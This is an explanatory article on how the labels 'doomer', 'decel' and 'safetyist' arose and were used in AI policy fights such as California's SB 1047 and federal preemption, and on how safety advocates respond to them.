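# "Doomer," "decel" and "safetyist": pejorative labels in AI policy fights and how advocates respond

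## Where the labels come from and why people use them

"Doomer," "decel" and "safetyist" are labels for people who want laws or company practices to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The labels come mostly from opponents, who often mean them as insults. A neutral term is "AI safety advocates." Many of these advocates worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically worsens humanity's prospects. Their most committed opponents are accelerationists, who think companies should develop AI faster and with few restrictions.

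The argument reached the general public in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Lawmakers soon took up the subject, and the labels appeared in the fights over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models, and over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

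### Doomer

In debates about AI, a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who use the word differ on how likely someone must think this is to count as a doomer.

"Doomer" is older than the quarrel over AI. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about peak oil, where some members expected society to collapse as the oil ran out. One Canadian who called himself a doomer used his website to urge readers to refit their homes for the apocalypse and think twice about having children. On 16 September 2018, according to Know Your Meme, a catalogue of internet jokes, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a cartoon of the doomer as a depressed, hard-drinking 23-year-old with "no hope of career advancement." MEL Magazine's *4chan’s ‘Doomer’ Memes Are a Strange Frontier in Online Extremism* lists "doomer" with other rhymes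 on "boomer," including "gloomer," "zoomer" and "bloomer." "Boomer" was by then a common way to mock people as old and out of touch, and "doomer" still carries some of that mockery.

In arguments about climate change, "doomer" came to mean a fatalist who thinks disaster is certain and action pointless. That meaning fits the AI debate badly, since even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who thinks extinction is very likely, argues for drastic action to prevent it.

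AI researchers already used "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022 the subject had a mass audience, and by the following April "doomer" was common enough for people to argue about whom it covered. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked online whether he was one, since he doubted that robots would take over but feared that machine-made misinformation would undermine democracy. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, answered with a list of criteria. By its definition, doomers make up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, have no evidence for them, have consumed too much science fiction, want AI stopped, believe that only they and a chosen few can stop it, and ask frightened people for support. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh criterion, that doomers ignore trade-offs.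 Weiss-Blatt concluded that Marcus was not a doomer but that Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris met all seven criteria. The criteria describe a dishonest way of arguing and don't mention how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Because the first one calls the scenarios fake, anyone who accepts the definition has already accepted that doomers are wrong about the risk.

### Decel

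"Decel" is short for "decelerationist," someone said to want to slow AI progress. The word comes from the circles around effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the movement's first known posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Some effective altruist donors fund much AI safety work.

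*Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's February 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, describes the founders as reacting to a technology industry that they thought had become a monoculture, afraid of its own products. "Decel" was their word for anyone with a passive, overly cautious approach to the future. Asparouhova's best example is the comfortable employee of a big technology company, who may have no views on extinction. The founders did not object to all safety work. One of them, who posts as Bayeslord, called "reliability engineering" valuable and said the people who had to lose were "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry."

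The word spread quickly. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024), in a post of 29 July, defined a decel as someone who expects the rapid development of AI and other new technologies to do serious harm and therefore wants progress "deliberately slowed down." The entry does not mark the word as an insult. Its example, from the news site TechCrunch in November 2023, fits the definition loosely, because the decels it describes, including Elon Musk, had signed the pause letter but "are still in favor of building new AI tech" and simply want more care.

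### Safetyist

"Safetyist" comes from "safetyism," a word that Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt popularized in *The Coddling of the American Mind*, their 2018 book about American universities. They meant a culture that treats safety as sacred and so refuses to trade it off against anything else. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber applied the criticism to AI in their 2024 book *Boom*. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* reproduces, they write that "AI safetyism" dominates Silicon Valley, and that the obsession with alignment (making AI systems' goals match human ones) could "become an existential risk in itself" by holding back progress.

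The connotation of "safetyist" depends on the speaker more than that of "doomer" or "decel," and other writers use it neutrally. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, uses "AI safetyists" as a counterpart to "AI ethicists" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). The policy commentator Anton Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, uses "safetyists" as the ordinary name of a political faction, even while accusing it of exaggeration.

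### Three people and one reporting law

Suppose an engineer puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 2%, an economist at 30% and a philosopher at 90%. Suppose also that a legislature is considering a law requiring AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a public agency.

The engineer supports the proposal because a 2% chance of losing eight billion people comes to 160 million expected deaths, which seems ample reason to require some paperwork. The philosopher also supports it but thinks it is far too weak. The economist opposes it, believing that only the largest companies could afford to comply and that the work would move to less careful countries.

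Which of the three counts as a doomer depends on how the word is used. Some people reserve it for estimates above about 80%, which fits only the philosopher. Others apply it to anyone who thinks the danger worth serious worry, even at 5%, which adds the economist but still excludes the engineer. In a fight over the bill, though, opponents are likely to use it for the bill's supporters. That would include the engineer and the philosopher but not the economist, whose estimate is fifteen times the engineer's.

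"Doomer" confusingly describes both a forecast and a position on policy. A legislator who hears that doomers wrote the bill may reasonably ask whether extinction is probable, decide that it isn't, and vote no. That would answer the philosopher but not the engineer, whose case needs only one chance in fifty. "Decel" refers only to policy, but it fits this example no better, because a duty to report incidents need not slow anything down much.

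### The reasons for using them

Accelerationists argue that if AI can cure diseases and make the world richer, then people die or stay poor in every year that it arrives late, even though nobody can name them. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented a form of murder. Tech Policy Press quotes the manifesto's creed, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development." Hobart and Huber cite the precedents of nuclear energy and fracking, whose opponents, in their view, considered the dangers of a technology but forgot the harm of doing without it. The e/acc founders add that people learn what a technology does by building it. To someone who believes all this, "decel" is a fair description of a person whose caution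 harms others.

The argument is serious, and rough arithmetic shows which estimates it depends on. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a rule that delayed it by a year would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. On the engineer's 2% estimate of extinction risk, the rule is worth having if it removes more than about three-eighths of that risk. On the philosopher's 90%, removing even 1% of the risk is enough. These sums count only people now alive, and a reporting law would delay AI by far less than a year. Accelerationists and safety advocates therefore disagree about how large the danger is, how much a given rule would reduce it, and how long the rule would delay AI, and none of the three labels helps answer those questions.

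Accelerationists also doubt their opponents' motives. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the debate from the news agency AFP, reports that they accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, and that they speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, likened "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion in 2023, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex." If the belief is a kind of faith, rebutting its claims one at a time has little point, and calling it a faith may seem like the honest response. But accelerationists' motives are also open to suspicion because, as eNCA notes, they make their fortunes from the technology's success.

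Critics on the left are similarly suspicious of the companies but reach the opposite conclusion about regulation. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, responded to a week in September in which Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all urged a slowdown. Whatever the executives believe, Lennard argues, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms," and it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe how such talk can benefit the companies. It makes the product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, gives executives a privileged role when governments write the rules, and steers those rules toward hypothetical future machines and away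 from copyright, surveillance and pay.

The point about flattery is hard to dismiss, though a fear can be convenient for a company and still be correct. The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms has weaker support. Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Erich Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew in the months after the open letters, although many other things were happening then. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling ethics problems. Both studies concern risk talk in general, so they don't show what effect the word "doomer" has.

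Other people just want a short name. Some researchers in Berkeley who work alongside safety advocates use "doomer" without malice for a set of beliefs that often go together: that extinction is likely, that AI will pass from harmless to overwhelming very fast, and that such an AI will pursue its goals single-mindedly. "AI pessimist" would also describe researchers like Timnit Gebru, who is as pessimistic about the AI industry as anyone but scathing about talk of extinction. "AI safety" is too broad because it includes work on much more ordinary failures. People will find some name for a movement with donors and a political programme, and Yudkowsky's own suggestion, "AI notkilleveryoneism," did not catch on.

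### People the two camps leave out

Many people belong to neither of the two sides the labels suggest. Bristow and colleagues wrote about a related dispute between researchers who study present harms such as biased software ("AI ethics") and those who study the loss of control over powerful AI ("AI safety"). They describe the stereotype of each camp and argue against it. Both camps distrust the companies and support many of the same policy proposals. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether freely available models are dangerous and how far anyone can steer the technology, and their answer to one question does not determine their answers to the others. The paper also lists other groups, including e/acc, security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and people outside the rich countries. Bristow and colleagues worry about division because political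 scientists regard the sorting of opinions into exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict, partly since it leaves fewer people who can credibly tell their own side that the other has a point.

Häggström divides the AI debate into three camps, ethics, safety and acceleration, and notes that someone has proposed an alliance between each pair. In a public debate in June 2023, the ethicist Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist LeCun argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Häggström himself favors an alliance of ethics and safety against the accelerationists. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists because both grew out of the same futurist movements and, Torres expects, will race for superintelligence together once they think it is safe. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* instead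 divides the field into people worried about the far future, people worried about the present, and people with commercial and national-security motives. A single scale from doomer to booster would put Mitchell next to LeCun and has no obvious place for Torres.

### Usage in late 2026

By September 2026 news outlets were using "doomer" as a category. On the 15th Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) set Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, against Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who calls that nonsense. AFP's guide, published the same day under nearly the same headline, described three groups: "doomers," "accelerationists" and a cautious middle of large companies. Accelerationists chose that name for themselves, but "doomers" is largely their opponents' word. AFP counted Amodei as a doomer although his company builds some of the most advanced AI systems. Altman is even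 harder to place. Techdirt treated him in 2023 as a leading example of AI panic, AFP put him in the cautious middle, and Lennard, writing a day before AFP, counted him among the doomsayers. Later that month McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices instead of two sides.

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies "decel" to the accelerationists' own choice of president. It opens with Andreessen's manifesto and the e/acc posters who held the same ideas before him, and it mocks the movement for steadily harming itself. The headline uses "decel" for a politician who failed to deliver the acceleration his backers wanted, regardless of his views on extinction.

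## The labels in the fights over SB 1047 and federal preemption

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power, along with expensive modified versions of them. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), the version that reached the governor would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model did not cause or enable a "critical harm," such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have required them to write and publish a safety plan, assess each model before release, keep the ability to shut down models they still controlled, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not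 comply.

A person could support or oppose all this without any view on human extinction. The bill caused little stir at first. Senator Wiener had expected people to start yelling, but in February he said most of the feedback was positive, according to *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* (Albergotti, 2024). The state Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1.

### The case against the "doomers" behind the bill

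The public fight over SB 1047 began in early summer. The loudest opponents were Y Combinator, which funds startups, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, saw serious questions behind what could look at first glance like a quarrel between "doomers" and "accelerationists." Wiener compared the fight to the gang war in *West Side Story*. When someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things."

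Some writers went much further. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* blamed the bill on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believe in human extinction and pay the salaries at the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a fuller case in the technology publication Pirate Wires. His article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, argued that doomers led almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT came out, and that legislators listened to them because nobody else had shown up. Ball wrote that the U.S. Senate calmed down after hearing from more than 150 people with many views, while Wiener, in Sacramento, relied on the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder. He added that Wiener already knew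 the movement through its donations to housing campaigns, and that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the bill.

Much of this account is factual and relevant, since voters may reasonably want to know who drafted a bill, who paid them and whether they stand to profit. But it is incomplete. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources from that side, describes another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, as an ordinary progressive nonprofit that joined because it wanted a public computing cluster. The third, Encode Justice, began as a group of teenagers. According to the blog, Hendrycks gave up about $20 million in company equity after critics raised the conflict of interest. The donors' beliefs also do not show whether the bill's audits would have worked.

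Other opponents raised objections that did not depend on a label. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the bill had little evidence behind it, set arbitrary thresholds, dealt with federal matters, and would hurt open-source development by making developers liable for what others did with their models. From the New World quoted those objections, then offered to make explicit what Lofgren had "implied far more carefully" and brought in the "Doomer billionaires." That added a motive to her argument but no further reason to think the bill would harm open-source software.

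The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that nobody would build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, wanted laws against harmful uses, such as fake pornography of real people. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, sympathized with the aim of SB 1047 but thought its drafters had overlooked large models trained by public bodies and coalitions of researchers. In a letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) credited Wiener with good intentions but argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead.

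### Wiener's answer

Wiener mostly ignored the labels and argued about the bill's text. Wiener's public letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), called the bill "a focused, narrow, and light touch approach to AI safety" and answered the two firms' claims in turn. Y Combinator had said that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that the penalty was for perjury, which means knowingly lying under oath. Wiener answered the charge that startups would face new lawsuits by saying that the $100 million threshold excluded them and that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue under ordinary liability law. Wiener also said that companies could not escape the bill by leaving the state, since it applied to anyone doing business in California, and that the shutdown rule did not apply to open models once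 they had left the developer's control.

The letter does not mention doomers, effective altruism or donors. It names Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as authorities on the danger. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, took the same position with Lofgren in August, calling innovation and safety complementary.

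Wiener's side was sometimes less restrained. The senator dismissed opponents of the bill as the "loudest voices." Ball resented this because the opponents included hundreds of academics and several senior Democrats. The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked a16z's campaign under the headline *Lies and deception*, and other supporters of the bill said that investors simply wanted to avoid regulation. These replies also questioned motives, although Lovely based his accusation on specific false statements about the bill.

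The dispute over the text led to amendments. Kohler records that they replaced "reasonable assurance" with the weaker standard of "reasonable care," dropped a planned new agency, and removed the criminal penalties for perjury. Those penalties had raised fears of prison, which Wiener had called baseless. Some of the other changes came from Anthropic, which had withheld support from the earlier version and then gave the amended bill a measured endorsement. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter of 19 August but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill."

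### The vote and the veto

In late August the Assembly passed the bill 49–15 and the Senate passed the final version 29–9. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, again called it "a light touch, commonsense measure." The campaign against the bill did not come close to defeating it in the legislature, but opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine over the summer. The labels may have contributed to that growth, but so may the lobbying, Nancy Pelosi's public opposition and the arguments about open-source software.

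Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted evidence-based rules that kept pace with the technology. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he expressly rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

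Newsom used none of the three labels. His demand for "empirical evidence and science" resembles the complaint about unscientific doomers, but Lofgren had made the same demand without the insult, so we can't tell from the wording where Newsom got it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that the governor had offered none of these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

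Many supporters did not believe the stated reasons. Astral Codex Ten points out that hardly anyone had opposed the bill for sparing small models, and that critics had demanded guarantees that it would spare them. It suggests that outside influence may have swayed Newsom, particularly that of Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and who reportedly lobbied against the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. The evidence for Conway's influence is circumstantial, but Newsom would have had at least as much reason to listen to a major donor and three of the largest AI developers as to people posting about doomers.

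Later events also suggest that the word was not decisive. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill of Wiener's that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Accelerationists were still talking about doomers, but the new bill required less and met milder opposition from the industry.

Ball's language also softened. He had been warning readers about a "doomer echo chamber." Shortly afterward, in a post-veto passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he called the AI safety movement broadly pro-science and a long-term friend of people who want technological progress, and said he had always thought so. He proposed working together on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

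### The first attempts at preemption

The next fight was over whether states should write such laws at all. In the spring of 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Donald Trump's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted for removal once its defeat was clear. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had briefly negotiated a compromise with Cruz, led the removal. She said Congress should not stop states from protecting children, artists and others before it had passed protections of its own.

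That autumn Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump backed the idea, but members of both parties resisted, and the leaders gave up in early December. The White House had also drafted an executive order, which leaked in November. The Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025) reports that lawyers and policymakers thought parts of the draft were overbroad and possibly illegal, and noticed how much power it would give to David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. Trump signed an order on 11 December. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.

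"Doomer" is a very poor description of many of the people who resisted preemption. Blackburn was defending laws such as Tennessee's, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has challenged each of the administration's moves, is a civil liberties group. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, and that argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

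### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, while the administration was pursuing preemption, Sacks argued in a post that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with more than $1 billion from effective altruist donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the $1 billion figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose criteria for identifying doomers had appeared in Techdirt two years earlier. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI and concluded that much of their money came from a few people: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy was by far the largest source. Weiss-Blatt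 called the result a top-down movement that only looked grassroots.

The map supports a serious point about concentrated money. An earlier version of the tally, in Techdirt (2023), put effective altruist funding at half a billion dollars since 2014, excluding work on nearer-term subjects such as privacy and jobs. Legislators who hear from ten nonprofits may think they are hearing ten independent opinions when one foundation funds most of the groups. Two of the donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, which critics accuse of wanting regulation that would favor it (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

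A list of grants cannot show that anyone changed their mind about AI, so Sacks's claim about public opinion needs more evidence. The grants also paid for research as well as publicity. Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI more beneficial than harmful. But the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, and the survey doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the donations. Sacks then weakened his argument at Davos in January 2026 by saying that optimism about AI was much lower in Western countries generally (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*), which a campaign aimed mainly at Americans would not explain.

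In the reply that Roytburg quotes, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson did not dispute the sums, but said that the organization believes in technological progress, that AI could speed up science and economic growth, and that leaders "across the political spectrum" share its concern about the risks. This answers the accusation of hostility to technology but not the question of influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, addressed influence more directly. Adelstein said that most people's worries (cheating, bias and lost jobs) "are not the ones the billionaires talk about." If the donors had manufactured the public's distrust, the public would probably share their main fear. Adelstein also pointed out that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it, and said the organizations on the map were more fragmented than Sacks implied.

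Sacks kept using the phrase after leaving the White House and starting a super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections. Other critics cited larger totals. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post report of a study by the Bull Moose Project, which put past spending by a network of "doomer" donors at $5.9 billion, nearly six times the sum Sacks had cited. Moskovitz's foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also pays for global health and other causes unrelated to AI, so its donors' total spending is a poor measure of their spending on AI.

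### Super PACs and the Bores primary

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Donors to Leading the Future, the largest fund on the accelerationist side, include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first major target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, put the group's spending against Bores at $7.6 million. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million.

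The attack ads that drew the most notice criticized Bores for his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores says he quit over that work. The criticism was strange because the group behind the ads had a Palantir co-founder among its donors, but it was likely to hurt him in a Democratic primary. It is unclear whether any of the ads called Bores a doomer. The same network did use the label with the press. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, an advocacy group allied with Leading the Future, told the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" that did not care whether America fell behind. If the ads avoided the word, the most likely reason is that it meant little to Manhattan voters, who cared a lot about immigration enforcement.

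CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported that Bores lost the 23 June vote. Industry opponents of regulation could claim a success, but Bores's supporters in the industry had outspent them, and many things besides AI affect a crowded local race. The result is therefore very little evidence of the effect of the money, and even less of the effect of a label that voters may not have seen.

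### September 2026

The labels had been in use for more than three years when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on 8 September that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it may kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there, publicly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction.

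Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Opponents of SB 1047 had used that phrase against the bill in 2024, and Wiener had called it "evocative but misleading." House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. On 14 September, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported.

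So years of talk about doomers had not made the subject too embarrassing for politicians to take up. The label may still have discouraged some of them, and nobody knows how Congress would have reacted without it. The clearest sign of reluctance in Solender's report came from a senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions" to the office usually damage their own credibility. That lawmaker was judging the prediction itself, and would have responded the same way if nobody used the word "doomer."

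### Preemption at the end of 2026

Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules by the end of November. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original.

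The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A draft they circulated in June would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents, which SB 1047 had also largely covered.

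Some safety advocates do not object to preemption as such. Wiener said in 2024 that he would welcome a strong federal law overriding SB 1047. Their position therefore depends largely on how strong the federal rules are, and Democrats will have more say over that when they take control of the House in January. On 19 November Trahan proposed that the federal law set only a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. California could then keep any rules tougher than the federal ones, which the campaign for preemption set out to prevent.

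## Reject, reclaim, reframe or answer in kind

Wiener ignored the labels and argued about the bill, which suits a legislator who has one to defend. Advocates who spend years talking to reporters, donors and voters about AI risk have to decide how to respond to the labels, and they have never agreed.

### Refusing the name

*Some reasons to not say doomer*, a forum post by Ruby, argues for dropping the word. Ruby addresses it mainly to people who say "doomer" without malice, and worries most that the word turns a belief into a trait. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely on present evidence can change their mind next month, but that is harder for someone who is a doomer and has a side, with friends on it. Ruby quotes the investor Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, who advises people to let as few things as possible into their identity because they can't think clearly about whatever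 is in it. Ruby also objects that outsiders chose the name and that it is ambiguous, since guests at a party each defined it differently. Ruby would rather people spelled out what they meant, or said "AI pessimist" if they needed something short. Spelling it out is clumsy, but Ruby thinks the clumsiness may be useful because it discourages people from discussing each other instead of arguments.

The word also makes many people look like one organization. A reader of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay critical of AI safety advocates, complained that writing about "a singular AI doomer movement" made it easy to act superior. If critics group the engineer with the 2% estimate and the philosopher with the 90% estimate into one movement, they can blame each for the other's mistakes.

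Ruby's readers objected that critics still need a short name for the advocates. When told that "AI safety" now meant other people, one reader preferred a rude label to an inaccurate one, and offered to switch once the advocates agreed on a better name. Another thought the word hardly mattered, because social media would sort people into tribes whatever they called each other.

Ruby's advice to say what you mean works in an essay but not in a headline. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced a feature for MIT Technology Review that used "doomers" as shorthand for a group including Hinton, Bengio and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Some critics make a distinction that advocates can use. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) separates AI safety from AI doom, which helps anyone who wants safety rules but thinks extinction unlikely. The distinction is less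 helpful for Scott Alexander, the blogger Pinker was answering, because he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Alexander has also written a post explaining why he is not as much of a doomer as some.

Toner (2025) has her own reasons to dislike "safetyist," since some people still believe that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 as part of a safetyist plot. She says the board fired him because he was not consistently candid. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, she argues that the word does not fit the AI safety advocates she knows, who are early adopters of technology and like long-shot bets with huge payoffs. She proposes instead a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, between "dynamism," a world of constant experiment and competition, and "stasis," a world regulated for stability and control.

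Toner admits that some AI safety proposals promote stasis. She mentions the 2023 push to license the training of advanced models and the common assumption that fewer leading AI projects are better. Her least favorite example is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which suggests that surviving certain inventions might require real-time surveillance of the whole world. But an AI that took control from people would end dynamism too. Toner therefore favors measures such as transparency rules, whistleblower protection and outside audits, which give people more information and leave them free to act on it.

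Her defense of the advocates' character is the weaker part of this argument. People who love long-shot bets can still demand extreme precautions, since almost any sacrifice looks small beside eight billion deaths, and critics of safetyism will not be reassured that a calculation supports those demands. Postrel's distinction is more useful because it lets a critic attack licensing without denying the danger, and an advocate can concede that criticism while still supporting audits.

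### Calling oneself a doomer

Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur, started a show called Doom Debates in 2024. Shapira asks every guest, after a jingle, "What's your P(Doom)?" His own answer is about 50%. In *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*, a conversation with the writer Robert Wright, he says, "I am an AI doomer." Wright had introduced him as one "in the non-pejorative sense" and remarked that people worried about AI disagree about whether to embrace the word.

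Shapira thinks "doomer" is a workable label because the idea behind it does not shock ordinary people. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, he says that when he asks people without a technical background whether AI might go rogue and kill everybody, about three-quarters simply nod along, though he admits they don't lose sleep over it. The figure is his own impression, and it reflects reactions to the forecast, which may differ from reactions to the label.

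He also doesn't fit the stereotype that doomers hate technology. He runs four AI coding agents at once, calls himself a transhumanist, and believes that today's AI does far more good than harm. Opponents have come on the show despite its name. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, Shapira (2026) lists among past guests Dean Ball, who had written about the doomers behind SB 1047. Shapira also says that the show is perhaps 1% of the way to the influence he wants, and that 96% of its audience is male.

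Ruby had considered reclaiming the label but was not persuaded. People in the "rationalist" community, which overlaps with AI safety, cheerfully answer to "rats," so a group can make a name less hurtful by adopting it. But being a rationalist is a lasting membership, while an opinion about AI should change with the evidence, and a friendly label can make an opinion as hard to change as a hostile one can. Shapira could reply that he asks people for a number, which is easy to revise. Still, lowering his own number to 3% would be awkward because he hosts Doom Debates.

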